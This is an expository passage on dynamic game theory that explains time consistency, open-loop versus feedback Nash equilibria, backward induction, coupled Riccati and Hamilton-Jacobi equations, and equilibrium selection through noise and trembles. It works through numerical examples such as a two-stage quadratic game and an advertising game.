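The choice does not always affect costs. Suppose player 2's cost also included u1² in full (β = 1 in Başar's version). Player 2 would then want the same second action as player 1, and a small departure from it would not change player 2's cost to first order. The slope would therefore give player 2 no reason to push harder, and every rule in the straight-line family would lead to the open-loop path. The two players would effectively be a team, since each could add the other's first-stage effort to their own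 cost without changing any decision. *Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game*, which studies a two-stage quadratic game where both players have dynamic information, proves more generally that the equilibrium costs are unique if and only if the game can be made equivalent to a team problem or a zero-sum game.

### A warning sign in the formula

We can see without doing any algebra that the two equilibria that failed both have second-stage actions that depend on x0, which is irrelevant by then. For a general initial state, the open-loop action is u1 = −x0/4 and the threat is u1 = 3x1 − x0.

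Suppose one game starts at 7, another starts at 14, and both reach x1 = 4. The truncated games are identical, and the best action in each is −2. The threat rule prescribes 5 in the first game and −2 in the second, while the open-loop plan prescribes −1.75 and −3.5. If identical situations have only one best action, a rule that prescribes different actions in them must be wrong in at least one.

A strategy's dependence on the initial state is easy to miss once numbers have replaced the symbols. The threat u1 = 3x1 − 7 looks like an ordinary feedback rule, but its constants may depend on where the game started. It helps to check where each constant comes from and whether it would change if the game had started from a different state.

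A rule's reference to the past is a reason to run the test, but the rule may still pass. The two drivers who choose Tuesday's side of the road based on Monday's events use memory and pass. A rule may also need an earlier value of a variable because that value is part of the state. Rules that use only the current state can also fail, and the rule u_i = x in Buratto's example fails badly.

### Games in which a fixed list of actions passes

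An open-loop strategy may depend on the initial state, but in some games the equilibrium actions depend only on time. If the same list of actions is best from every starting state, it is still best after an unexpected change in the state, so the open-loop equilibrium is strongly time consistent. Economists have looked for such games because open-loop equilibria are usually much easier to derive than feedback ones, as Cellini, Lambertini and Leitmann (2004) point out in *Perfect Uncontrollable Differential Games*.

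The condition involves each player's Hamiltonian, a standard tool for problems in continuous time. It adds the player's current payoff to the rate of change of each state, multiplied by what a small increase in that state is worth to the player over the rest of the game. These values are called costates. Each player chooses the action that maximizes their Hamiltonian. The optimal action does not respond directly to the states if

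∂²H_i/∂u_i∂x_j = 0

for every state x_j, where H_i is player i's Hamiltonian and u_i is player i's action. The condition may hold at once or only after the solved costates have been substituted. The equations that determine the costates must be free of the states as well. Cellini and colleagues call games with this property state-redundant or perfect.

Their main example is an advertising game that Leitmann and Schmitendorf published in 1978. Two firms compete for market share until a fixed time T. Take the symmetric case without discounting, and write y for a firm's own share and a for its advertising rate, with z and b for its rival's. The firm maximizes the integral of py − a, where p is the profit per unit of share, and the shares change according to

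dy/dt = −δy + a − ca²/2 − kyb

dz/dt = −δz + b − cb²/2 − kza.

A firm's share decays at rate δ. Its own advertising raises the share, with diminishing returns governed by c, and its rival's advertising takes away an amount proportional to the share it has. Let λ be the value to the firm of a little more share for itself, and μ the value to it of a little more share for its rival. The firm's Hamiltonian is

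H = py − a + λ(dy/dt) + μ(dz/dt),

and setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

−1 + λ(1 − ca) − μkz = 0.

The rival's share z appears in the last term, so at first sight the condition fails. But z affects neither the firm's profit nor the change in its own share. It could matter to the firm only if the rival's advertising responded to z. If both firms advertise according to time alone, there is no such response and μ = 0. The last term then vanishes, leaving

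a = (λ − 1)/(cλ) if λ is at least 1, and a = 0 otherwise.

The value λ satisfies dλ/dt = λ(δ + kb) − p and is zero at time T, when additional share no longer earns anything. Because neither firm's share appears in this equation, both firms' advertising can be computed backwards from T without knowing the state, which confirms the assumption that advertising depends on time alone.

For example, let p = 1, δ = 0.5, k = 1, c = 2 and T = 10. Each firm starts by advertising at a rate very close to 1/6. The rate falls to 0.1 at about time 7.9 and to zero at about time 8.6, because share gained after that would not earn back its cost. Suppose a scandal at time 5 cuts one firm's share from 20% to 10%. Its profits fall, but a further percentage point of share is worth as much to each firm as before, so neither has a reason to change its advertising. The same is true for every pair of market shares,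 so the equilibrium passes the test.

The test must include the costate equations as well as the mixed derivative of the Hamiltonian. In the second stage of the two-stage game, player 1 minimizes the Hamiltonian u1² + λ(x1 + u1). Its mixed derivative is zero because it contains no product of state and action. The open-loop equilibrium is still not strongly time consistent, because λ equals 2x2 and so depends on the state.

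The test must cover the player's own state as well as the rival's. Cellini and colleagues write the condition only for the rival's state, and this leads to a mistake in *Degenerate Feedback and Time Consistency in Dynamic Games* (2005), a revised version of their paper. It presents a second advertising game, in which firms choose how much to produce and also advertise to raise the price that consumers will pay. The paper classifies the open-loop equilibrium as strongly time consistent because the Hamiltonian separates states from actions. But revenue contains the product of a state, the firm's market size A, and an action, its output q. In one case the model permits, the two goods are unrelated, the price is A − q and production costs 1 per unit. At A = 5 the best output is 2. If A unexpectedly turns out to be 7, an output fixed at 2 earns 8, while an output of 3 would earn 9, so the fixed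 plan fails the test.

Other classes of games do pass, but for a different reason than the Leitmann-Schmitendorf game. Reinganum (1980), in *A Class of Differential Games Where the Closed-Loop and Open-Loop Nash Equilibria*, identified games whose closed-loop equilibrium depends only on time. Payoffs in these games are exponential in the state, as Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero (2018) explain in *Stochastic differential games for which the open-loop equilibrium is subgame perfect*. If the state moves at a rate that depends only on the actions, starting from a higher state multiplies all of a player's remaining payoffs by the same factor, so the player's best actions stay the same.

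Fershtman (1987), in *Identification of classes of differential games*, developed a way to find such games by changing the state variable. This change leaves the open-loop equilibria the same, so the task is to find a variable that makes it clear they do not depend on the initial state. In one of Fershtman's examples, the state is the probability that an event, such as a competitor's entry into a market, has already happened. The players' actions affect only how likely the event is from now on if it has not yet happened, and what they earn until it does. The probability that it has not yet happened multiplies every payoff they can still influence, so it does not affect their decisions.

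Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero extend these results to games with random shocks. For each player, they require a single function h of the state x to link the payoffs to the equations for the state. The value of the rest of the game to that player is then ψ(t)h(x) + ζ(t), where ψ and ζ depend only on time. When the player compares actions, h(x) multiplies every term that depends on the action, so the best action is the same in every state. The player therefore loses nothing by ignoring the current state, even though shocks keep moving it.

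## How to construct an equilibrium by working backwards

The single-stage test checks proposed strategies, but we can also use the same comparison to find them. We solve for the actions at the last stage, then work back stage by stage to the first. If every step has a solution, this procedure, known as backward induction or dynamic programming, gives a feedback Nash equilibrium.

### The algorithm

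1. At the last stage, leave the state as a letter. Only one round of actions remains, so the players face a one-stage game, with a different version for each state. Find a Nash equilibrium of every version.
2. Record the equilibrium actions as a function of the state. These are the strategies for the last stage. Also record each player's cost-to-go as a function of the state.
3. Step back one stage. Each player now minimizes the cost of this stage plus the cost-to-go from the state it leads to. This is again a one-stage game for every state, so solve it and record the results in the same way.
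4. Repeat until the first stage.

For two players, write g1_k and g2_k for their costs at stage k, and V1_k and V2_k for their costs-to-go. The procedure solves the equations

V1_k(x) = min over u of [ g1_k(x, u, v\*) + V1_{k+1}(f_k(x, u, v\*)) ]

V2_k(x) = min over v of [ g2_k(x, u\*, v) + V2_{k+1}(f_k(x, u\*, v)) ]

where u\* is the action that attains the first minimum and v\* the one that attains the second. After the last stage, V1 and V2 are the costs that the players attach to the final state. These are Bellman equations, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. They are coupled because the first contains v\* and the second contains u\*. A single decision-maker only has to find a minimum at each state, but two players need a pair of actions that solves both equations at once. Hungerländer states the same recursion for any number of players.

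We can show by induction that the result is strongly time consistent. At the last stage, the recorded strategies form an equilibrium from every state, because we chose them that way in step 1. Now suppose they do so from stage k + 1 onwards, and let player 1 depart from them at stage k in some state x, and perhaps at later stages too. The game then moves from x to some state y, and player 1's cost from there is at least V1_{k+1}(y), because the strategies are an equilibrium from y. Player 1's total cost is therefore at least the cost of stage k plus V1_{k+1}(y), and u\* already minimizes that sum. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the strategies also form an equilibrium from every state at stage k.

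This argument does not depend on how the game reached x, so the conclusion holds whatever the players did before. It also shows that if the others follow feedback strategies, a player who remembers every past state can do no better than one who sees only the current state.

Conversely, any feedback equilibrium that holds from every stage and state must satisfy both equations everywhere, so finding all their solutions gives all such equilibria.

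### Solving the two-stage game

We already know that player 1's best action in the second stage is u1 = −x1/2. It leaves x2 = x1/2, so the costs-to-go are

Player 1: (x1/2)² + (x1/2)² = x1²/2

Player 2: (x1/2)² = x1²/4

In the first stage, player 1 minimizes u0² + x1²/2 and player 2 minimizes v0² + x1²/4, where x1 = 7 + u0 + v0. Setting the derivatives to zero gives u0 = −x1/2 and v0 = −x1/4. Substituting these into the state equation gives x1 = 7 − 3x1/4, and hence x1 = 4. The solution is

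u0 = −2, v0 = −1, x1 = 4, u1 = −2, x2 = 2.

Player 1's cost is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and player 2's is 4 + 1 = 5. From a general initial state, x1 is 4x0/7 and the costs are 12x0²/49 and 5x0²/49.

To check an off-path state, suppose player 2 raises the state by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, so that x1 = 6. Player 1's strategy then prescribes −3, at a further cost of 18. Either −2, the action planned on the path, or −4 would cost player 1 20. After player 1 plays −3, the state ends at 3, so player 2's cost is 9 + 1 = 10, twice its equilibrium value.

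Player 1's cost is higher here than in the open-loop equilibrium, where it is 9.19, and is four times its cost in the threat equilibrium. This is because player 2 can count on player 1 to remove half of whatever is left after the first stage. If player 2 pushes by one unit less, the final state rises by only half a unit, whereas it would rise by a full unit if u1 were fixed. Player 2 therefore pushes by 1 instead of 1.75. Player 1 would gain from a binding promise not to make up for player 2's shortfall, but without one, player 1 will always prefer to make up for it once x1 is known.

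### Linear strategies and quadratic costs

The costs-to-go in the two-stage game are multiples of the squared state, and the strategies are multiples of the state. This pattern holds in linear-quadratic games generally. Take one state variable and let

x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k + cv_k.

At each stage player 1 pays q1x² + r1u² and player 2 pays q2x² + r2v², with r1 and r2 positive. Suppose we already know that the costs-to-go from the next state y are P1y² and P2y². Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

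u = −(bP1/r1)y and v = −(cP2/r2)y.

Both actions depend on y, which itself depends on both actions. Substituting them into the state equation resolves this:

y = (a/D)x, where D = 1 + b²P1/r1 + c²P2/r2.

The next state is thus a multiple of the current one, and so are both actions. The costs-to-go from x are again multiples of x², with the new coefficients

new P1 = q1 + (P1 + b²P1²/r1)(a/D)²

new P2 = q2 + (P2 + c²P2²/r2)(a/D)²

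These are the coupled Riccati equations, in which each player's coefficient depends on the other's through D. In the first stage of the two-stage game, P1 = 1/2 and P2 = 1/4, so D = 7/4 and the next state is 4/7 of the current one. The formulas then give 12/49 and 5/49, as before.

With several state variables the coefficients become matrices. If the state equation is x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Cv_k, the next state is y = Fx, where

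F = D⁻¹A and D = I + BR1⁻¹BᵀP1 + CR2⁻¹CᵀP2,

and player 1's recursion becomes

new P1 = Q1 + Fᵀ(P1 + P1BR1⁻¹BᵀP1)F.

Player 2's has the same form, with C in place of B and the index 2 in place of 1. Hungerländer also allows a constant in the state equation and target values for the states and actions. The strategies then have a constant term too.

The solution at a stage is unique if two conditions hold. First, each player's minimization must have a single solution, which requires R1 + BᵀP1B and R2 + CᵀP2C to be positive definite (in the one-variable case, r1 + b²P1 and r2 + c²P2 must be positive). Second, D must be invertible. This is always true with one state variable and no negative weights in the costs, because D is then at least 1. With two state variables it can fail, even if neither player's cost can be negative.

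For example, consider a last stage with state variables x and z. Player 1 adds u to x, and player 2 adds v to z. Player 1 pays u² plus the square of x + 4z, and player 2 pays v² plus the square of x + z, with x and z taken at their final values. In terms of their values before the move, the players' conditions for a best reply are

Player 1: u = −(x + 4z)/2 − 2v

Player 2: u = −(x + z) − 2v

For given x and z, these are two parallel lines, which coincide if x = 2z and otherwise never meet. So there are infinitely many equilibria from states where x = 2z and none from any other state. Randomizing does not help, because with quadratic costs the best reply to a random action is the best reply to its average.

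### Continuous time

In continuous time we can think of the stages as becoming shorter and shorter. If each stage lasts a time h, a player's cost for the stage is roughly h times a running cost L, and the state changes by h times its rate of change f. Putting this into the Bellman equations and letting h shrink to zero gives

−∂V1/∂t = min over u of [ L1(x, u, v\*) + (∂V1/∂x) f(x, u, v\*) ]

−∂V2/∂t = min over v of [ L2(x, u\*, v) + (∂V2/∂x) f(x, u\*, v) ]

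These are the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations. The expression in brackets is the player's Hamiltonian, with the slope of the cost-to-go as the costate.

Buratto's example, in which each player pays for effort and for the square of the final state, shows how to solve them. With two players, the state changes at the rate u + v. By symmetry we can try V = px² for both, where p depends only on the time left, s. Each player's best action is then −px, and the equations reduce to

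dp/ds = −3p², with p = 1 when s = 0.

The solution is p = 1/(1 + 3s). With the state at 1 and one unit of time left, each player's cost is 1/4, which matches the figure given earlier for the subgame perfect equilibrium.

This shortcut works for linear-quadratic games in general. The Hamilton-Jacobi equations reduce to the continuous-time Riccati equations, which are ordinary differential equations for the coefficients of the costs-to-go. Bressan, in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, points out that their solution may become infinite after a finite time. This happens in the example if each player is rewarded for the square of the final state instead of penalized for it. Then p starts at −1 and equals −1/(1 − 3s), which has no finite value at s = 1/3, so the method gives no equilibrium for a game longer than that.

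In *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, Starr (1969) uses the Riccati equations to study tenants who heat adjoining apartments. Each tenant's cost combines the expense of running a heater with the discomfort of being away from the preferred temperature, and heat flows through the wall they share. Each would be best off if the neighbor did nearly all the heating. Starr computes the feedback equilibrium for two identical apartments when it is 40 degrees colder outside than the tenants' preferred temperature. Each tenant's cost would be 7% lower if they coordinated their heating.

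Outside the linear-quadratic class, the equations are much harder to solve because they are partial differential equations, so we have to find V1 and V2 over a whole region of states instead of following a single path. Bressan shows that with two or more state variables they are also usually ill-posed, which means that an arbitrarily small error in the final costs can produce a huge error in the solution. Ripples in the cost-to-go grow exponentially as we work backwards, at a rate inversely proportional to their length. In the time it takes one ripple to grow tenfold, a ripple a tenth as long grows ten-billionfold.

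The instability arises because the equations for V1 and V2 are coupled. Player 2's action depends on the slope of V2 and affects player 1's cost, so the equation for V1 depends on the slope of V2. The equation for V2 depends on the slope of V1 in the same way. If the players' actions enter the costs and the state equation separately, we can represent each effect by an arrow in the space of states, and the equations are ill-posed unless the arrows point in the same direction. With one state variable, the arrows are two numbers that need to have the same sign, but with more state variables they have to line up exactly, and almost any small change to the game destroys the alignment. In zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain, both effects vanish and the problem does not arise.

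### What Starr and Ho found

When there are no random shocks, a single decision-maker does equally well with a fixed list of actions or a feedback rule. Starr and Ho (1969), in *Further properties of nonzero-sum differential games*, examined whether this result and Bellman's principle of optimality still hold when several players have different aims. The work, which they first issued as a technical report, *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (1968), includes a small game in which the two kinds of strategy lead to different outcomes.

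Two players each choose 0 or 1 at each of two stages. Their first choices lead to state 0, 1 or 2, and every move has a cost for each of them. In state 2, the only equilibrium of the last stage is for both to choose 0, at a cost of 2 each. If player 1 switched to 1, player 1's cost would be 3. Starr and Ho solve the other two states in the same way and then solve the first stage, where player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1. These choices lead to state 2, and each player's total cost is 4.

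If the players fix their choices in advance, there is again only one equilibrium, but now player 1 chooses 1 twice and player 2 chooses 0 twice. The game passes through state 0, and the total costs are 3 and 2, both lower than in the feedback equilibrium. The players cannot keep this outcome if both react to the state in the last stage, because one of them then gains by changing their first choice to alter the other's second choice.

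Starr and Ho also write that in a table of all feedback strategies, only the pair found by working backwards is a Nash equilibrium. That is true only if a pair must be an equilibrium from every state. Suppose player 1 always chooses 1 and player 2 always chooses 0, whatever the state. Against an opponent who never reacts, any rule just produces a fixed sequence of actions, and each player's sequence is already the best one. These rules are therefore a Nash equilibrium from the start of the game, with costs of 3 and 2.

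In continuous time, Starr and Ho trace the difference between the two solutions to a single term. In the feedback case, player i's costate λ_i satisfies

dλ_i/dt = −∂H_i/∂x − Σ (∂H_i/∂u_j)(∂ψ_j/∂x),

where ψ_j is player j's strategy and the sum runs over all the other players. The open-loop equation is the same without the sum. In each product, the second factor is how much player j reacts to a change in the state, and the first is how much that reaction matters to player i.

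The two-stage game has a similar term. The derivative of player 2's cost with respect to v0 is

2v0 + 2x2 + 2x2(du1/dx1).

If u1 is fixed, the last term is zero and player 2 chooses v0 = −x2. Under the feedback rule, du1/dx1 = −1/2, so the last term is −x2 and player 2 chooses v0 = −x2/2.

The extra term disappears if there is only one player, since nobody else can react. It also disappears in two-player zero-sum games, where each player's action is already the worst possible for the other, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the other's cost. Starr adds that it disappears when all players share the same goal. In the Leitmann-Schmitendorf advertising game, the term is zero because neither firm's advertising reacts to market shares. Otherwise, the open-loop and feedback equilibria generally differ.

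The principle of optimality holds that whatever the state and time, the remaining decisions of an optimal strategy must be optimal from there on. For a single decision-maker, this is just a consequence of minimizing total cost. With several players, Starr and Ho argue, it depends on an assumption about how everyone will behave later, and this assumption can rule out outcomes that all of them would prefer. Their example is a game played twice in a row. In each round the costs to players 1 and 2 are:

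| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 9, 9 | 5, 0 |

The only equilibrium of a single round is for player 1 to choose 0 and player 2 to choose 1, at a cost of 4 each. No other outcome of a single round is better for both. Working backwards gives these choices in both rounds, for a total cost of 8 each. But if both players chose 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, their total cost would be only 5 each.

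That plan requires player 2 to accept a cost of 5 in the first round and trust player 1 to do the same in the second. But in the second round, player 1 can reduce its own cost from 5 to 4 by choosing 0, which raises player 2's cost from 0 to 4. Player 2 can foresee this and will not agree to the plan unless player 1 is bound to it. The backward solution is strongly time consistent, but it leaves both players worse off than an enforceable agreement could.

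### When a stage has no equilibrium, or several

If only one player acts at each stage and has finitely many actions, every step of the algorithm has a solution, because a finite list of costs has a smallest entry. When players act simultaneously, there may be no equilibrium. In Bressan's example, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar if the sides match, and the other wins it if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

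If such a game arises in even one reachable state, the whole game has no strongly time consistent equilibrium in pure actions (actions chosen without randomizing), even if no player would ever want to go to that state. If the players can randomize, a one-stage game with finitely many actions always has an equilibrium. The cost-to-go is then an expected cost, and the algorithm can continue. A game with finitely many stages, states and actions therefore always has a feedback equilibrium, though it may involve randomizing.

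When actions vary continuously, Bressan proves that a one-stage game has an equilibrium in pure actions if three conditions hold. Each player's set of permitted actions is closed, bounded and convex, so any weighted average of two permitted actions is also permitted. Costs are continuous, and each player's cost is convex in that player's own action. These conditions are not necessary, since the two-stage game has an equilibrium even though its actions are unbounded.

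When we work backwards, the conditions on costs must hold for the current stage's cost plus the cost-to-go. Convex costs at every stage do not guarantee this, because the cost-to-go can jump at a state where the later equilibrium changes abruptly. Starr also warns that if we replace continuous actions with a finite grid, the new game may have no equilibrium in pure actions even though the original game has one.

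If a one-stage game has several equilibria, we have to choose one before moving to the previous stage, and the choice can affect every earlier stage. Starr describes a "dating game" in which two people choose between a football game and a fashion show. They prefer different events, but each would rather go to either one together than go alone. Suppose each person's penalty is 1 for going together to their own favorite, 3 for going together to the other's, and 4 for going alone. Going together to either event is then an equilibrium.

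Suppose there is an earlier stage in which player 1, the football fan, can end the game by staying at home at a cost of 2. If both players would go to the football game, player 1 goes out and incurs a cost of 1. If both would go to the fashion show, player 1 stays at home. In the second case, player 1's decision depends on what would have happened on a date that never takes place. Both solutions are strongly time consistent.

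The players must make such a choice for every state with more than one equilibrium, whether or not they expect to reach it. If the last stage has ten such states with two equilibria each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose equilibria for that stage alone, and each can lead to different strategies earlier on. The choice may also depend on the past, as in the example of the two drivers, but then the result is not a feedback equilibrium.

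Starr calls a continuous-time game normal if this problem never arises. The players' Hamiltonians must have exactly one equilibrium at every time and state, for all values of the costates, and working backwards from every final state must produce paths that the game permits. In other games, the players also have to agree on which equilibrium to expect. If each person in the dating game expects the other to give way, they go to different events and each incurs a cost of 4.

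## Which surprises the equilibrium withstands

Backward induction solves the game from every state, so its strategies remain best replies after the state has been displaced, whatever the cause. In the two-stage game, x1 may be 6 instead of 4 because player 2 misread a dial, because both players changed their minds, or because of the weather. Player 1's best action is −3 in each case.

The displacement can still raise player 1's cost-to-go, which is 8 at x1 = 4 and 18 at x1 = 6, and no strategy can recover the difference of 10. Strong time consistency guarantees only that player 1 does not increase the loss by keeping to the equilibrium strategy.

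### What a displacement costs

Let w be the distance between x1 and its value on the equilibrium path. For any x1, choosing u1 instead of the best action −x1/2 raises player 1's cost by 2(u1 + x1/2)², as we saw when testing the equilibria. To find this increase under each equilibrium, we only need the action it prescribes at the displaced state.

| Equilibrium | Displaced state x1 | Prescribed u1 | Best u1 | Error | Player 1's loss |
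|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 4 + w | −2 − w/2 | −2 − w/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop | 3.5 + w | −1.75 | −1.75 − w/2 | w/2 | w²/2 |
| Threat | 2 + w | −1 + 3w | −1 − w/2 | 7w/2 | 24.5w² |

The threat equilibrium does so badly because its rule has player 1 push the state in the wrong direction, raising it when it is already too high. For a straight-line rule with slope s, the loss is 2(s + 1/2)²w².

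These losses compare player 1's action with the best one available at that point, so the equilibrium with the smallest loss need not have the lowest total cost. Suppose w is random, with mean zero and variance σ², and both players keep to their strategies. Player 1's expected total cost is then 12 + σ²/2 in the feedback equilibrium, 9.19 + σ² in the open-loop equilibrium and 3 + 25σ² in the threat equilibrium. It is lowest in the threat equilibrium if the standard deviation σ is below about 0.51, in the open-loop equilibrium if σ is between about 0.51 and 2.37, and in the feedback equilibrium if σ is higher. But if player 1 can see x1, the open-loop and threat strategies are no longer equilibria once there is any noise, because player 1 could lower its expected cost by switching to −x1/2 in the second stage. The reduction would be σ²/2 in the open-loop case and 24.5σ² in the threat case.

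### Choosing an equilibrium by adding noise

This suggests a way to choose among the uncountably many equilibria of the two-stage game. Add a random shock to the first state equation,

x1 = x0 + u0 + v0 + w,

where w has mean zero and can fall in any interval with positive probability. Every state is now reachable even if nobody departs from the plan, so player 1 has to expect to carry out whatever the rule prescribes there. The expected penalty is the average of 2(u1 + x1/2)² over all possible values of x1. It is zero only if u1 = −x1/2 everywhere, apart from a set of states that has probability zero. Any other rule can be improved, however small the shocks are.

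In the first stage, the noise adds σ²/2 to player 1's expected cost and σ²/4 to player 2's, whatever they do, so the solution is again u0 = −2 and v0 = −1. The noisy game has one Nash equilibrium for every σ, and as σ shrinks to zero, only the feedback equilibrium remains.

Başar's *On the uniqueness of the Nash solution in linear-quadratic differential games* (1976) goes back to this idea. In the plenary lecture, Başar extends the method to any number of players and to nonlinear state equations, with shocks that are independent across stages. If the shocks were correlated, past ones would help predict future ones and would have to become part of the state.

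The shocks must also be able to move the game to every state. Suppose w is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. Player 1 chooses −x1/2 if x1 is at most 2.1, but pushes the state to 100 if x1 is higher. With u0 = −1 and v0 = −4, as in the threat equilibrium, x1 always lands between 1.9 and 2.1, so player 1 never has to carry out the threat. If player 2 pushes by 3.9 instead of 4, x1 exceeds 2.1 half the time and player 2's expected cost is about 5,000. Neither player gains by deviating, so a threat equilibrium still exists with this noise.

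Even when shocks reach every state, the incentive to abandon a bad rule may be tiny. If σ = 0.01, player 1 saves only 0.00005 by giving up the open-loop plan. The selection argument assumes that players respond to any gain, however small.

It also assumes that the remaining game has only one equilibrium at each state. The two drivers who choose Tuesday's side of the road based on what happened on Monday can keep doing so despite a little noise, because each still strictly prefers to match the other.

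Even when noise leaves only one equilibrium, that equilibrium may not be strongly time consistent. Başar gives a continuous-time example in which one player observes the state and the other must fix all actions in advance, so the second player cannot react if the state is displaced. In such mixed games, even the player who sees the current state may need to remember the initial one, because it determines what the other player will do later.

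### Trembling hands

Around the same time, game theorists were using small mistakes for a similar purpose. According to Başar, the 1976 paper was submitted to the *International Journal of Game Theory* in August 1974, and Reinhard Selten's followed in September. Selten (1974) wrote *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* to fix a gap in subgame perfection, which still allowed some irrational behavior in parts of the game that the players never reach. Selten came to regard the earlier use of the word "perfect" as premature.

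In the new definition, players sometimes make a move they did not intend, called a tremble, so every possible move at every decision has at least some small probability. The players know this and choose their best strategies accordingly. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of these games with trembles as the probabilities of a tremble go to zero. Selten proves that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium. A perfect equilibrium is always subgame perfect, but the converse is false.

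In the two-stage game, a tremble in v0 moves x1 just as a shock does, so it also rules out the threat. But trembles can also rule out equilibria that shocks to the state do not. Suppose that in the last stage, two people each decide whether to sign a contract that saves each of them 1 but takes effect only if both sign. If neither intends to sign, neither can gain by signing alone. This is an equilibrium whatever happened earlier, so it is strongly time consistent, and shocks to the state do not affect it. But if each might sign by mistake, the other has a reason to sign, and only the equilibrium in which both sign remains.

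A third approach puts the noise in the payoffs. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, give each player a small random bonus that only that player sees. They assume that only one player moves at a time and that all players except possibly one see only a limited stretch of the past. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium that survives the noise is Markov perfect.

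In one of their examples, a chain store faces a new potential competitor in every period. The competitor decides whether to enter, and the store then decides whether to fight or accommodate. Each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period. Without the bonuses, there are equilibria in which the store fights half the time, which makes competitors indifferent about entering. They can then enter more often after an accommodation than after a fight, which makes the store indifferent about fighting.

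Small private bonuses break these ties. The next competitor cannot see what happened before the current period, so the store has no reason to take it into account. The current competitor therefore expects the same response from the store whatever happened in the previous period, and stops reacting to the past too. Fighting then deters no one, and if the bonuses are small enough, the store always accommodates and every competitor enters. Bhaskar and colleagues note that the argument fails if players move simultaneously, because two players can then give each other a reason to react to the same past event. The two drivers move simultaneously, so the argument does not apply to them.

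### Shocks that are still to come

A displacement that has already happened does not change the rest of the game. But shocks that players expect later can change the value of being in each state, so a strategy that was optimal without them may no longer be optimal.

Linear-quadratic games are an important exception. Suppose a player's cost-to-go from the next state is P times its square, and the players' actions would bring that state to y if there were no noise. With a shock w of mean zero and variance σ², the expected cost-to-go is

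E[P(y + w)²] = Py² + Pσ².

The players cannot influence the second term, so each compares actions as before. The cost-to-go one stage earlier is again a multiple of the squared state, plus a constant, and the same reasoning applies back to the first stage. Noise raises the players' costs but leaves their feedback strategies unchanged. This is a form of certainty equivalence, in which players can act as if each future shock will equal its average.

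Engwerda, van den Broek and Schumacher (2000), in *Feedback Nash equilibria in uncertain infinite time horizon differential games*, prove a similar result for games that go on forever with continuous noise. When players minimize their average cost over time, linear feedback rules are an equilibrium with or without noise if they solve the game's Riccati equations and keep the state stable.

The shocks do not have to be normally distributed, but they must have mean zero and must not depend on the state or the actions. If a shock with a known mean m hits the two-stage game just before it ends, player 1's best second action is −(x1 + m)/2. If the noise instead affects how well player 1's effort works, so that x2 = x1 + (1 + w)u1, the best action is −x1/(2 + σ²). Player 1 makes less effort because more effort now adds more uncertainty.

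Costs that are not quadratic also break the result. For small shocks, the expected cost-to-go is approximately

E[V(y + w)] ≈ V(y) + (σ²/2)V''(y).

If V is quadratic, its second derivative V'' is constant and the correction does not affect players' choices. Otherwise, players have a reason to steer toward states where the cost-to-go curves less. Suppose player 1's final cost is x2⁴ instead of x2². From x1 = 3, the best second action is −2 without noise. If a symmetric shock with variance 0.75 is still to come, the best action is −2.5, because the shock raises the risk of a large final state.

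In nonlinear games, more risk can worsen or ease the conflict between players. *Strategic exploitation of a common-property resource under uncertainty* (Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2013) studies players who harvest a shared resource that reproduces at an uncertain rate. The players overexploit the resource in every case, but more risk increases the overexploitation in some cases and reduces it in others.

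Control theorists also use "certainty equivalence" for a stronger property. It holds if players who measure the state with error can apply the rule for a perfectly observed state to their best estimate. A single decision-maker in a linear-quadratic problem with normally distributed noise can do this, but Başar shows in *Stochastic Differential Games and Intricacy of Information Structures* that the property generally fails in games.

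### When the game itself changes

Strong time consistency means that the equilibrium strategies remain optimal if the same game restarts from a different state. It does not cover changes to the state equation, the costs or the list of players.

Suppose the players have reached x1 = 4 as planned and then learn that the second state equation has become x2 = 2x1 + u1. Under the old strategy, player 1 still chooses −2, which brings the state to 6 and makes player 1's remaining cost 36 + 4 = 40. Choosing −4 would bring the state to 4 and lower that cost to 16 + 16 = 32. Following the old strategy therefore adds 8 to player 1's cost, even though the players are still on the planned path.

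A change in costs has a similar effect. If player 1's second effort becomes three times as expensive, the old action costs 4 + 12 = 16 at x1 = 4, while −1 would cost 9 + 3 = 12.

A new player changes the best replies. Suppose a third player joins in the second stage, adds an action z to the final state and has the cost x2² + z². In the new equilibrium, player 1 and the newcomer each choose −x1/3. From x1 = 6, each pushes the state down by 2, and player 1's remaining cost is 4 + 4 = 8. If the newcomer still pushes by 2 but player 1 keeps to the old rule and pushes by 3, player 1's cost is 1 + 9 = 10.

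### Preparing for changes

The most direct remedy is to solve the game again after the change. In the first example, this lowers player 1's remaining cost from 40 to 32. But the players chose their first-stage actions for the original game and can't revise them. Player 1's total cost is 4 + 32 = 36, and player 2's is 1 + 16 = 17. Had both known about the change at the start, they would have chosen u0 = −3.5 and v0 = −1.75, and their costs would have been about 18.4 and 6.1. The players also need time to find the new equilibrium, and each must expect the others to switch to it.

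Maskin and Tirole prove in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* that in almost all games with finitely many stages and actions, slightly changing the payoffs leaves a Markov perfect equilibrium near each original one. The exceptions involve ties, as in their example where player 2 sees player 1's choice and is indifferent between two replies. A Markov strategy then has to ignore player 1's choice. A tiny change in payoffs can give player 2 a reason to reply differently to each choice, which is enough to reverse player 1's choice.

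Players who can foresee a possible change can include the feature that might change in the state. For example, the second equation could be x2 = ax1 + u1, where a is 1 or 2 and player 1 learns its value before acting. The rule u1 = −ax1/2 is best in both cases. If a = 2 has a probability of one third, the players choose u0 = −2.8 and v0 = −1.4 in the first stage instead of −2 and −1, because a high x1 may become more harmful.

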